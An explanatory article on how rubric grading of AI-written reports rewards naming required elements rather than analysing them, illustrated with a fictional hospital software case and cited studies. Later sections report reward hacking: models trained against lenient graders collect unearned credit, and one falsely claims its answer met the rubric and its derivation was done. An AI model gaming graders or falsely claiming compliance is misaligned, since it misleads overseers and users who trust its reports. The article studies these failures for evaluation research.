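# Mentioning every required element without substance in AI-written reports

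## What is the difference between mentioning a required element and addressing it?

People who commission or grade AI-written reports often work from a list of *required elements* that each report must contain, such as risks, limitations, alternatives and stakeholders. A writer addresses an element by working out what it means for the question at hand. A writer who merely mentions it spends a sentence or two on it, in words that would suit almost any report. Both reports would pass a check that only covers whether the element is present.

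### Reports without an answer key

The reports come from *research agents*, AI systems that search for sources over many steps and write a long report from them. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that works for 5 to 30 minutes, draws on hundreds of online sources and returns a report with citations. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) presents a Google agent that can run overnight and have due diligence reports ready for analysts by morning. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial agents, whose reports averaged from about 1,800 words (Perplexity) to about 7,500 (Google's Gemini).

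In mathematics and coding, a known final answer or automatic tests can settle whether the work is correct, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A report on an open-ended question has neither, because it has to be accurate, complete, relevant and well reasoned all at once. Two competent analysts could recommend different purchases to the same client and both write good reports. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, distinguishes search, which starts from a well-specified question with a closed answer, from research, which also involves breaking down what the client wants, checking sources against one another and building an argument from them.

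A *rubric* usually takes the place of an answer key. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model writes. A *criterion* is one written requirement. In the most finely divided rubrics, which they call atomic, each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, so the evaluator decides only whether the text meets it, not to what degree.

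For the rubrics of Sharma and colleagues, human experts wrote between 20 and 43 criteria for each of 101 research tasks and weighted each criterion from −5 to +5. Things a report should have get positive weights, and faults such as factual errors or irrelevance get negative ones. A *grader*, here a language model, reads the report and gives a verdict on each criterion. The weighted verdicts add up to one number, which is a *coverage score* if it is the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met.

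Whether mentioning an element is enough depends largely on the criteria. "The report discusses the risks of the purchase" is a *presence check*, which a report passes by containing the required element, however the writer handles it. Mahmoud and colleagues call such criteria "presence-based" and include those that check whether a report mentions a topic, lists entities or contains a disclaimer.

### A hospital considers a scheduling system

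Suppose a hospital asks a research agent whether to buy software that assigns nurses to shifts. The agent recommends the purchase. The software would save a net $200,000 a year, mainly because the hospital would hire fewer temporary nurses from agencies. The hospital, the software and all the figures are fictional. The rubric requires risks, limitations, alternatives and stakeholders, and under "Risks" the agent writes:

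> Adopting a new scheduling system carries risks, including data security concerns, staff resistance and difficulties of integration with existing software. The hospital should monitor these risks closely and prepare suitable mitigation plans.

Nothing in this passage is false, but it would be just as true if you replaced "scheduling" with "payroll" and "hospital" with "school". Deleting it would not affect the recommendation. An element is *mentioned* in this sense when the writer names it or describes it in general terms without reasoning about the case.

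Now take a different passage under the same heading:

> The risk most likely to reverse this recommendation is unrecorded shift swaps. Nurses here trade shifts on paper, and the software would have no record of those trades, so it would count some shifts as filled when nobody is coming. Ward records show 1,200 such swaps last year. If one in four leaves a gap, and an agency nurse costs $900 a shift, the hospital pays $270,000 a year, which is more than the software saves. The purchase breaks even at about 890 unrecorded swaps. The hospital should try the software on two wards first, and sign the full contract only if nurses there start entering their swaps.

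This element is *addressed*. The writer has analysed it for the case at hand, with reasons or evidence, and stated how it affects the conclusion. A reader learns which risk matters most, how it would arise and how large it is, and the advice changes from "buy" to "try it on two wards, then decide". Unlike the generic passage, this one also gives readers something specific to correct. The figure of one in four is an assumption, so a head nurse who knows that most swaps leave no gap can say so and redo the calculation.

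The generic passage names three risks and the analytical one names only one, so a grader who counted risks would prefer the wrong passage. Length doesn't distinguish them either, although analysis usually takes more space. An agent could stretch the generic passage to two pages, with a paragraph on each of a dozen risks, and the hospital would learn nothing more about its own decision.

The same difference applies to the other required elements. A writer who says "this analysis relies on publicly available information" has only mentioned limitations. To address them, the writer could explain that the savings estimate comes from two hospitals where nurses never swapped shifts on paper, so it is probably too high for this one. Addressing alternatives takes more than noting that other vendors exist; the writer could work out how much of the saving the hospital could get for free by requiring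 nurses to record swaps in its existing spreadsheet. Listing nurses, managers and patients as stakeholders is correct but not useful until the writer adds, for example, that night staff would lose the freedom to trade shifts directly and that their union must agree to the change.

Some passages fall between mentioning an element and addressing it because they are specific but unfinished. An agent might report that the vendor suffered a data breach in 2024 without considering whether the breach matters to the purchase. Some grading schemes account for such cases. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, scores the use of law from 0 to 3. A statute that appears only as background, or is weakly connected to the point, earns 1. Clearly using the statute for the core judgment earns 2, and also restating the rule or explaining how it applies or what effect it has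 earns 3. The grader instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), written for answers to general instructions, have five levels, from "superficial mention" to near-ideal treatment. Under those instructions, a longer list does not count as stronger coverage when its items are generic or repetitive. Under a criterion in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), meant for documents that a search engine returns, a text that lists aspects of its topic without elaborating on them gets no credit. None of these schemes uses the exact definition of "addressed" given above. They most often leave out the requirement that the writer state how the element bears on the conclusion, perhaps because an answer to a general instruction need not have a conclusion.

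Tests of AI-written text suggest that the difference matters in practice. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses SurveyBench, in which a language model tries to answer quiz questions using only passages from an AI-written literature survey. Across 20 topics, surveys from a system listed as DeepResearch scored 4.42 out of 5 for content but only 1.97 out of 10 on topic-specific questions. Another system scored lower for content (4.20) but higher on the questions (3.19). A survey can do badly on the questions because it omits a subject or because it covers it too thinly, so these scores don't isolate mere mention. They do show that a survey can be rated highly for content and still contain very little that a reader could use.

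### Omissions, errors and small matters

An *omission* is the simplest of the problems that resemble a mere mention. If the agent writes nothing about stakeholders, a presence check catches it. An omission may also do less harm than an empty passage. A hospital director who finds no section on risks knows to ask for one, but one who finds the heading with two sentences beneath it may assume that somebody has looked into the risks.

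An *error* is different again. Suppose the agent put the cost of an agency nurse at $90 instead of $900, arrived at $27,000 a year and concluded that swaps hardly matter. It would have addressed the risk but got it wrong. Asking for deeper analysis would not help, because the analysis is already deep enough; somebody has to check the figure. The grader instructions in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research agents, treat error separately for this reason: a report whose core factual claim contradicts a criterion gets 0 for that criterion, rather than the half mark for partial satisfaction, even if it contains related material.

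Errors can be hard to spot when they look like analysis. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the OPPO AI Agent Team classified the failures in about 1,000 agent-written reports. More than 39 per cent occurred when agents were writing content, notably through fabrication, in which they produced professional-seeming material without support. If an agent had invented the 1,200 swaps, the passage would still have appeared to address the risk. A grader therefore has to check both whether a report addresses an element and whether what it says is true.

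Some elements deserve only a sentence. Patients are stakeholders in the hospital's decision, but they never see the staff rota, and an agent could fairly write, "Patients are affected only if shifts go unfilled, which the section on swaps covers." That sentence addresses the element because it gives a reason and relates the element to the conclusion. A grader who demanded three paragraphs on patients would be asking for padding. Sharma and colleagues use weights to allow for differences in importance. Criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory, and the rest are optional. But a weight only sets how much a criterion counts towards the score, not how much analysis the element needs.

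### Three uses of a rubric

A rubric can be a test applied to a finished text, a list the writer sees while writing, or a reward used in training. The same shallow passage means something different in each case.

When a rubric serves as a test, the report is finished before anyone applies the criteria, so a grader who gives credit for mere mentions will overrate the report but cannot make it worse. Sharma and colleagues and *DRBench Pro* both use rubrics this way, on reports from research agents. If those reports are shallow, the agents write that way even without seeing the rubric, although their developers may have trained them on similar ones.

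When a client tells an agent to "include risks, limitations, alternatives and stakeholders", the agent sees the list of required elements, and that list can shape the text. *EvoRubrics* (2026) placed a machine-written rubric beneath medical questions and told the model to draft its usual answer first, then skim the rubric as an optional self-check and ignore anything that conflicted with sound medicine. This cautious wording suggests that the researchers expected a model to lean too heavily on a list unless told otherwise. In *LegalCiteTrust*, the writing system receives the subtopics in advance, so according to the benchmark's documentation, coverage measures adherence to a given structure, not the ability to spot legal issues. The hospital's agent also received its list in advance, so the hospital can't tell from a section on risks whether the agent would have thought of risks unprompted.

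Training goes further because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a language model grades each criterion and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria satisfied. If two generic sentences on risk receive credit, the model learns to write them, and may keep doing so for clients who never supply a list. StepFun trained its report-writing agent on weighted rubrics and counted a partly satisfied positive criterion as zero. Mahmoud and colleagues ran more controlled experiments on the same kind of training, but with answers to medical and scientific questions rather than research reports.

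The evidence is most direct for using rubrics as tests, where it comes from reports written by agents. The evidence on training comes largely from question answering, so applying it to reports assumes that the same incentives affect longer documents in the same way.

### Gaming and inability

A hollow risk section may be a trick to win credit, or it may have an innocent explanation. Such a trick is called *reward hacking*, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often by optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. But the hospital's agent may have had no access to the ward records, or it may have had them and failed to see that paper swaps would defeat the software. Kezendirane (2026) observes in *Hacking or Just Failing?* that a score that overstates what an agent has achieved may come from manipulation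 or from ordinary error.

Sharma and colleagues lean towards inability as the explanation. In the three agents they tested, failures to meet unstated requirements and to synthesise information made up 45 to 50 per cent of all failures. Because the pattern held across all three systems, they attribute it to fundamental limits of current architectures. That inference is weaker than it looks, because three companies that trained their agents under similar incentives could also produce agents with similar weaknesses.

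Work on coding agents suggests that inability only partly explains why models take shortcuts. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between a program's performance on tests the agent can see and its performance on hidden tests of the same specification. The gap was smaller for more capable models, as one would expect if weak models take shortcuts because they cannot do the job properly. However, there was still some gap for even the strongest models.

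The clearest evidence that inability is not the whole explanation comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared a model before and after rubric training on medical questions, using a strong grader during the training. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges who compared answers without seeing the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent. Before training, then, the model could already write the answers that the second group of judges preferred. After training, its answers were less accurate, concise and relevant. The experiment did not measure whether the model had stopped analysing things it could once analyse.

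A simple trial would narrow the question: giving the hospital's agent the same records without the list of required elements, and asking only which risk could overturn the recommendation. If it then finds the paper swaps and does the calculation, it already had the ability to do so. The cause might still be something more ordinary than gaming, such as a word limit spread over too many headings.

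## Why does a yes-or-no check pay for breadth instead of analysis?

An agent may write a hollow risk section because that earns credit or because it can't do better. Either way, a grader using yes-or-no criteria can give the section full marks, mostly because of how the points are added up.

### Adding up the verdicts

The usual way to turn verdicts into a number is *additive scoring*, the weighted sum described earlier. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and three other domains, gives the formula:

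score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight and s is the grader's verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Negative weights can bring the total below 0, in which case it counts as 0. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses this formula to score agents' research reports on the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), a system's overall score on DeepResearch Bench II is the share of criteria it passes on each task, averaged over the benchmark's 132 research tasks. This is the same formula with equal weights.

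A yes gives an element the maximum score of 1, so nothing more the agent writes about that element can add credit. If the hospital's rubric requires only that the report discuss risks, the passage advising the hospital to "monitor these risks closely" gets full credit. Working out that the purchase breaks even at about 890 unrecorded swaps wouldn't raise the agent's score.

Each criterion is also worth a fixed amount, however hard it is to meet. One medical rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concerns a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria, whose weights add up to 233 points. A response earns 10 points for listing concrete urgent warning signs, which takes medical judgement, and 8 for stating that the pain came after a car accident, which it can copy from what the patient has just said.

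The same point holds for a writer who is unsure of passing. The expected score is the sum of each criterion's weight times the probability of meeting it, divided by the sum of the positive weights (ignoring the cut-off at 0). Raising one probability by 0.1 adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight. The gain is the same whether the improvement took a phrase or a week of research, and whatever else the report contains.

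Because the points are added together, a report can make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose the hospital's rubric gives 5 points for identifying unrecorded swaps as a threat to the savings, and 1 point each for mentioning data security, training, integration, staff morale and vendor support. One report identifies the swaps and mentions none of the rest. Another misses the swaps but mentions the other five matters. Both score 50 per cent, though only the first would stop the hospital from signing a contract that loses money. Under a weighted sum, a report can score well even if it fails a criterion that Sharma and colleagues would treat as mandatory. *DRBench Pro* similarly warns that counting satisfied criteria can give similar scores to reports with different patterns of coverage. It therefore measures breadth and depth separately, but by depth it means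 following a chain of related points, which is not quite the same as analysing any one of them.

Anyone who wants a high score should therefore start with the criteria that take the least work to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* states that this is an argument about the objective, not a proof that training will lead a model to adopt this strategy. The argument also matters outside training, because a client who compares two reports' coverage scores can't tell which report earned its points by meeting the easiest criteria.

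A criterion is worth a fixed amount only if the grader recognises every criterion equally well. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score the grader gives to texts that meet it, minus the average for texts that don't. If a grader passes 95 per cent of the texts that meet one criterion and 5 per cent of those that don't, the gain is 0.9. If the figures for another criterion are 70 and 40 per cent, the gain is 0.3, so meeting that criterion is worth a third as much, even if the rubric weights the two equally. With Mistral-7B as the grader and yes-or-no scores, the average gain was 0.71, and it varied from one criterion to the next.

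Fan and colleagues worked with candidate responses to prompts, not research reports, and they did not compare analytical criteria with presence checks. If graders find it harder to judge whether a text explains something than whether it names something, which seems likely, then analysis is worth even less than its weight suggests. Nor is there an easy correction. When the researchers rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the share of groups of responses that came out in exactly the right order usually fell, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. (By "right order" they mean that a response meeting more criteria ranks higher, so their test of accuracy takes counting for granted.)

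### Ten criteria and a word count

An example with invented figures shows how strongly a yes-or-no check can favor breadth over analysis. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and the writer knows what they are. A 25-word mention of a criterion passes with probability 0.9. A 250-word analysis passes with probability 0.98, since even a thorough treatment sometimes fails to convince a grader. The last column of the table shows the results if a passing mention earns half a point instead of a full one.

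| What the writer does | Words | Expected points, yes or no | Expected points, half credit for a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses one element, omits nine | 250 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Names all ten | 250 | 9.00 | 4.50 |
| Names seven, analyses three | 925 | 9.24 | 6.09 |
| Analyses all ten | 2,500 | 9.80 | 9.80 |

With yes-or-no verdicts, a writer earns 9 points by naming every required element in 250 words. Expanding three of those mentions into analyses takes another 675 words and adds 0.24 points. Naming elements therefore earns about a hundred times as many points per word as analysing them, so a writer limited to 250 words would do better to use them all for naming.

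With half credit, naming all ten earns 4.5 points, and the same three analyses raise the total to 6.09, a gain of 1.59 instead of 0.24. It still makes sense to name all ten first, because naming earns seven to eight times as much per word, but adding analysis afterwards is now worthwhile. Suppose the writer subtracts 0.1 points for every extra 100 words because long reports irritate the client. Expanding a mention by 225 words then loses 0.225 points. That is more than the 0.08 points the analysis gains under yes-or-no scoring but less than the 0.53 it gains with half credit, so the writer adds the analysis only under half credit.

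The example also shows that a coverage score is little help to a client choosing between agents. The scores in the table are averages, and any one report will score higher or lower by chance. If the verdicts are independent, the client would need to grade about 110 reports from each writer to distinguish a gap of 0.24 points from chance at two standard errors. With half credit, one report from each writer would usually be enough to show the gap.

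Breadth scores better even when the writer can't see the rubric. If the writer has covered the obvious elements and has 25 words left, using them for deeper analysis adds about 0.009 points at the rate above. A new topic adds 0.9 points multiplied by the chance that it is on the list, so it scores more on average if that chance is above 1 per cent. With half credit for mentions, the threshold rises to about 13 per cent, which would rule out the least likely topics. This may be why so many AI-written reports include a paragraph on every topic that might count.

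All of this depends on a mention passing nine times out of ten. If the criteria demanded analysis and a mention passed only one time in ten, naming everything would earn 1 point and analysing three elements would raise that to 3.64, even with yes-or-no verdicts. Half credit could then do harm, because it helps only where mentions would otherwise get full credit. Sharma and colleagues graded reports once with a middle level for partly satisfied criteria and once with yes-or-no verdicts that counted those criteria as unmet. If a grader puts mentions in the middle level, mentions earn nothing under yes-or-no verdicts, and switching to half credit would give the shallow writer 4.5 points.

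*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem using two terms from information retrieval. The coverage score measures *recall*, the weighted share of the wanted content that a response includes, but not *precision*, the share of the response's units (roughly its sentences) that are both necessary and factually correct. Suppose ten sentences in a report satisfy all ten criteria, and the agent adds thirty true sentences that the hospital has no use for. Precision drops to 25 per cent, but recall stays at 100 per cent, so the coverage score doesn't change unless the rubric contains a criterion against padding.

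### What rubrics ask for

Such criteria are rare. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. The criteria, for 500 medical prompts, came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-generated rubrics. The researchers did the same for HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The table gives each type's share of the total weight.

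| What the criterion checks | RubricHub, medical | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Lists items | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 14.7% |
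| **All absence or correctness criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

About 1 per cent of the weight in each collection fits neither group. HealthBench is less one-sided partly because it includes criteria with negative points.

Criteria that a bare mention of a topic would satisfy, such as "The response discusses treatment options for X", make up only 3.3 per cent, so the 90.2 per cent figure overstates how much of the score an empty mention could win. The largest type requires a specific statement, for example that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A generic sentence would fail such a criterion. But the criterion tests only knowledge, not analysis, because a writer can pass it with a single sentence from a textbook, without considering what that sentence means for the patient who asked.

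Criteria for topics, lists and disclaimers are the easiest to satisfy by just naming things. Together they carry about 30 per cent of the weight in RubricHub and 36 per cent in HealthBench. By this rough count, the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are slightly more open to naming than the machine-generated ones in RubricHub, even though they have extra criteria against faults. The count is rough because the criteria were sorted imperfectly. For instance, the example given for lists in HealthBench requires the response to explain that two kinds of skin condition share features, which is closer to an explanation than to a list.

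Neither collection was made for research reports, but the rules for writing report rubrics also encourage concrete criteria that are easy to check. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* requires each criterion to state a single requirement that a grader can verify. It approves of asking whether a report cites the relevant article of the civil code, but rejects "Does the report conduct a sufficient and comprehensive discussion?" as vague. *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional questions in law and finance, requires true-or-false criteria on which a majority of readers should agree. About 40 per cent of the 4,014 criteria in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, specify a number, an event or a named document, so that graders have something concrete to look for.

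These rules are sensible, because a rubric full of words like "comprehensive" would produce scores that depend on who did the grading. But graders agree most easily on whether a name appears in a text, so a rubric writer who aims for agreement will tend to write criteria that check for names. This isn't inevitable. *LifeSearch* also has criteria for reasoning and analysis, and whether a report gets the hospital's break-even point right can be checked as objectively as whether it mentions a name.

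Splitting quality into small items may not make a model's scores agree more closely with experts' ratings. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, has language models score each item from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. Experts independently rated 45 of the reports. When the models scored broad dimensions such as analytical soundness, their scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the experts' ratings. After the researchers divided the dimensions into detailed items, the correlation was 0.64. It rose to 0.73 only when they added expert guidance on what to look for in each task.

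### Why faults are harder to list

Mahmoud and colleagues say that rubrics have few criteria against faults because a writer can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting a response should contain, but can hardly list all the ways it could be misleading, bloated, off the point, overconfident or subtly false. Before seeing any reports, the writer of the hospital's rubric could list a dozen things that a good one would include, such as cost, integration, training and the union. To write criteria against faults, the same person would have to foresee that one agent will pad its report with the history of nursing rotas, and that another will take its savings estimate from hospitals where nurses never swap shifts on paper.

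Many rubrics start from a good answer, which makes the imbalance worse. StepFun tried having language models draft criteria from model reports and people revise them. A good report shows what to include, but it contains no examples of what to avoid. StepFun also found that criteria drafted this way were often hard for a grader to apply, such as those about whether arguments were comprehensive enough.

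Checking for a fault also takes more work. A grader looking for a mention of data security can stop at the first one. To confirm that a report contains no false statements, the grader has to read all of it and know, or find out, what is true. Even a criterion against false statements won't catch a hollow risk section, since everything in it is true. Catching that section takes a criterion against emptiness, such as "contains no superficial discussion", which StepFun's rules would exclude as vague.

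### What an edit is worth

The argument so far relies on a formula and invented probabilities. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests it on real rubrics, without training a model. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that resemble what trained models do, then recorded how the additive score changed on a 100-point scale.

Naming a concrete item from the rubric without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average (interval 5.9 to 8.7), while naming only the topic lowered it by 0.4. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and inserting a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing the answers without changing their meaning, as a control, moved the score by 1.1 points, so only the 7.3-point increase is clearly larger than the effect of rewording.

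If the effects of the two edits add up, an answer that loses its most important advice and gains one technical term scores more than 6 points higher than before. The deletion lowers the score so little partly because a medical rubric has around 30 criteria, so an average one is worth only 3 or 4 points. The 7.3 points gained from a single name therefore equal about two average criteria. Perhaps the named items carried more weight than average, one name satisfied several criteria, or the grader accepted a name where the criterion required more. The experiment measures the rubric and the grader together, so it can't separate these explanations.

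The difference between naming an item and naming a topic is consistent with the sorting by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which criteria about bare topics carried very little weight. It also means that a shallow report can be specific and still score well. The hospital's generic passage, with its "data security concerns" and "staff resistance", would do well on a crude rubric but probably not on a detailed one. The agent could score well on the detailed rubric by writing "risks include unrecorded shift swaps, agency nurse rates, the vendor's 2024 data breach and the union agreement" without analysing any of them. That sentence looks far more expert than the generic passage, but the hospital would still not know whether to buy the software.

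The researchers repeated the experiment with 300 prompts in each of three other domains. They also tried adding substance, meaning correct and relevant material that no criterion required.

| Domain | Naming an item | Adding substance | Naming as a share of substance | Answers whose score naming left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | 66 of 300 |
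| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | none detectable | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | none detectable | 195 of 300 |

Mentioning required elements clearly raises scores in medicine, raises them slightly in dialogue, and has no detectable effect in writing or science. Treating the medical result as typical of all rubrics would overstate the problem.

The column for substance shows that real content raised scores more than names did in every domain, but these figures are per edit, not per word. In medicine, naming gains more per word if it takes less than about a third as many words as the added substance. Material that no criterion asked for also raised scores, which is odd because only the criteria count under the additive formula. Presumably the extra text led the grader to pass criteria that the original answer had failed. If so, adding substance is another way to raise the score through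 breadth.

The researchers also asked a grader whether each answer avoided repetition and contained only helpful material. In medicine, the share of answers that passed fell by 17 points after the edits that named elements and by 25 points after the edits that added substance. The same edit could therefore raise an answer's rubric score and make the answer worse for its reader.

The experiment doesn't include an edit that properly analyses an element the answer already mentions. Such an edit would be the counterpart of the 0.24 points in the ten-criterion example. The closest edit partly satisfied a criterion, which raised the medical score by 2.2 points. The answers were also short, averaging about 3,000 characters, whereas a research agent's report can run to thousands of words. One more name might add less to a report that already has hundreds of them.

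In science, 195 of the 300 naming edits left the score unchanged because the criteria often ask for a derivation. One criterion requires the response to derive a threshold energy, the least energy at which a particle collision can produce some new particle, from the four-momentum invariant. This quantity combines energy and momentum and has the same value for every observer. For a proton that hits another proton at rest and creates an extra proton and antiproton, a student writes down the invariant before the collision, sets it equal to the value for four protons' worth of mass at rest, and solves for the energy. The moving proton needs a kinetic energy of six times its rest energy. A sentence such as "the four-momentum invariant is important here" contains neither the steps nor the result, so a grader has no reason to pass it.

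The science rubrics also had fewer criteria, averaging 7.5 per question, some with negative weights, against 27 to 32 positive ones in the other domains. A term mentioned in passing could match fewer criteria on a short list. The researchers acknowledge that four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's structure. Still, the explanation based on derivations doesn't depend on physics. A criterion for the hospital's report could require the number of unrecorded swaps at which the software stops saving money, and an agent could mention shift swaps in every paragraph without meeting it.

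## Do graders give credit for a mention when the criterion asks for more?

When a criterion requires the break-even number of swaps, a report that merely mentions swaps will fail it only if the grader applies the criterion as written. A lenient grader may decide that the mention is close enough and pass the report.

### Measuring wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues isolated the grader's leniency by having different models grade the same answers against the same criteria. One model, the training grader, supplied the rewards used to train a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) to answer medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged those answers criterion by criterion without influencing the training. Credit from the training grader counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

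The researchers chose a weak and a strong training grader by comparing candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of the three stronger models. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly passed 10.3 per cent of all criteria in medicine and 19.8 per cent in science. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly passed 4.8 and 5.5 per cent. Another candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly passed 37.1 and 31.0 per cent and almost never wrongly failed a criterion.

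Such errors matter more during training, because a model that receives wrong credits learns to collect more of them. The *exploitation rate* tracks this. Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training grader had newly started to pass since the previous check, and calculated how much of their weight the three stronger models unanimously rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject ÷ weight of all new credits

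Suppose the grader starts to pass four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all three models reject only the pass worth 5. The exploitation rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent, even though three of the four new passes were sound.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

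By the end of training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was for criteria that three better graders agreed the answer had not met. The rate again rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, so the more capable models exploited the weak grader just as readily.

The three stronger models also make mistakes. They scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on agreement with medical and science experts, measured by macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and gives 100 for perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so part of its 15 to 28 per cent may be disagreement between equally good graders. Such disagreement is less likely to explain the rise under the weak grader, because the graders stayed the same and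 only the answers changed. Results on HealthBench, which a different model graded, are consistent with this. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

### What the wrong credits were for

The four training runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations, then wrote a sentence on what the training grader had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted these sentences by type. The examples below are invented and come from the hospital's report, not from the study's medical and scientific answers.

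| What the writer does | Share of wrong credits | What the criterion requires | What the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets one part of a compound criterion | 32.9% | Names unrecorded swaps as a risk and estimates their yearly cost | "Unrecorded shift swaps could leave wards short of staff." |
| Matches only the broad topic | 21.1% | States that the savings estimate is too high because the hospitals it came from had no paper swaps | "All savings estimates involve some uncertainty." |
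| Leaves the grader to infer the content | 17.9% | States that the nurses' union must agree to the change | "The hospital should consult staff representatives early." |
| Makes a claim without the required reason or contrast | 16.6% | Recommends a two-ward trial and explains why the hospital needs one | "The hospital should begin with a trial on two wards." |
| Substitutes a related idea | About 8% | Gives the number of swaps at which the purchase breaks even | "The software pays for itself within 14 months." |
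| Covers too few items | About 3% | Explains the effect on nurses, managers and patients | An explanation of the effect on nurses alone |

The clearest case of graders crediting a mere mention is when they accept a broad topic match. The sentence about uncertainty, for example, would fit any report that contains an estimate. Graders also credit a mere mention when they accept a claim without its reason and that reason is the analysis the criterion asks for, as in the two-ward trial example. These two types make up about 38 per cent of the wrong credits.

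A grader that infers content supplies what the writer left out. The sentence about staff representatives doesn't say that anyone has to agree to anything, but a grader that knows how hospitals work can fill in the union's role. When a report meets only part of a compound criterion, whether it counts as a mere mention depends on which part is missing. A report that names the risk but omits its cost has only mentioned the risk, while one that gives two of three required facts has left out a fact. Mahmoud and colleagues don't say how often the missing part was an analysis. If every case of these two types also involved a mere mention, the share of cases that did would rise from 38 to nearly 89 per cent, so the true figure probably lies in between.

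The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or over the course of training. The researchers take this as a sign of fundamental limits in grading against rubrics rather than weaknesses of one model. The same two models described and sorted all the failures, however, which may make the graders look more alike than they are. If the researchers are right, paying for a better grader will reduce the number of mentions that pass but won't much change what kinds pass.

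The most common error occurred even though the grader had instructions to pass a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, is looser because it allows a text to satisfy a criterion implicitly, through context or tone. That makes sense for a criterion about politeness, but if a criterion requires a reason, it could lead the grader to supply one that the text doesn't give.

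### Claims of compliance

A writer can also earn credit by saying that the work has been done. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that were prepared differently before rubric training on science questions. The baseline model first learned to imitate finished answers by a larger model, which had seen the rubric and was told to maximise its score. The comparison model wrote its own answers and, at each word, learned from the probabilities that a larger model with the rubric gave to the possible next words.

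One task asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its possible states. The baseline model wrote that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. The grader, Qwen3-32B, gave this answer full marks. The comparison model wrote out the formulas and scored 0.648.

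After 600 steps of rubric training, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the baseline model's responses and 1.7 per cent of the comparison model's. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses with instructions to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct or compliant. The baseline model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the comparison model's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

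Responses without a flag kept their original scores, so the baseline model's fall of 0.426 means that its flagged responses lost an average of about 0.57 each. The comparison model could not have lost more than 0.017, even if every one of its flagged responses had dropped from full marks to zero. Its steady score shows only that it rarely used the listed phrases, and the other 98.3 per cent of its responses might still lose marks under stricter grading.

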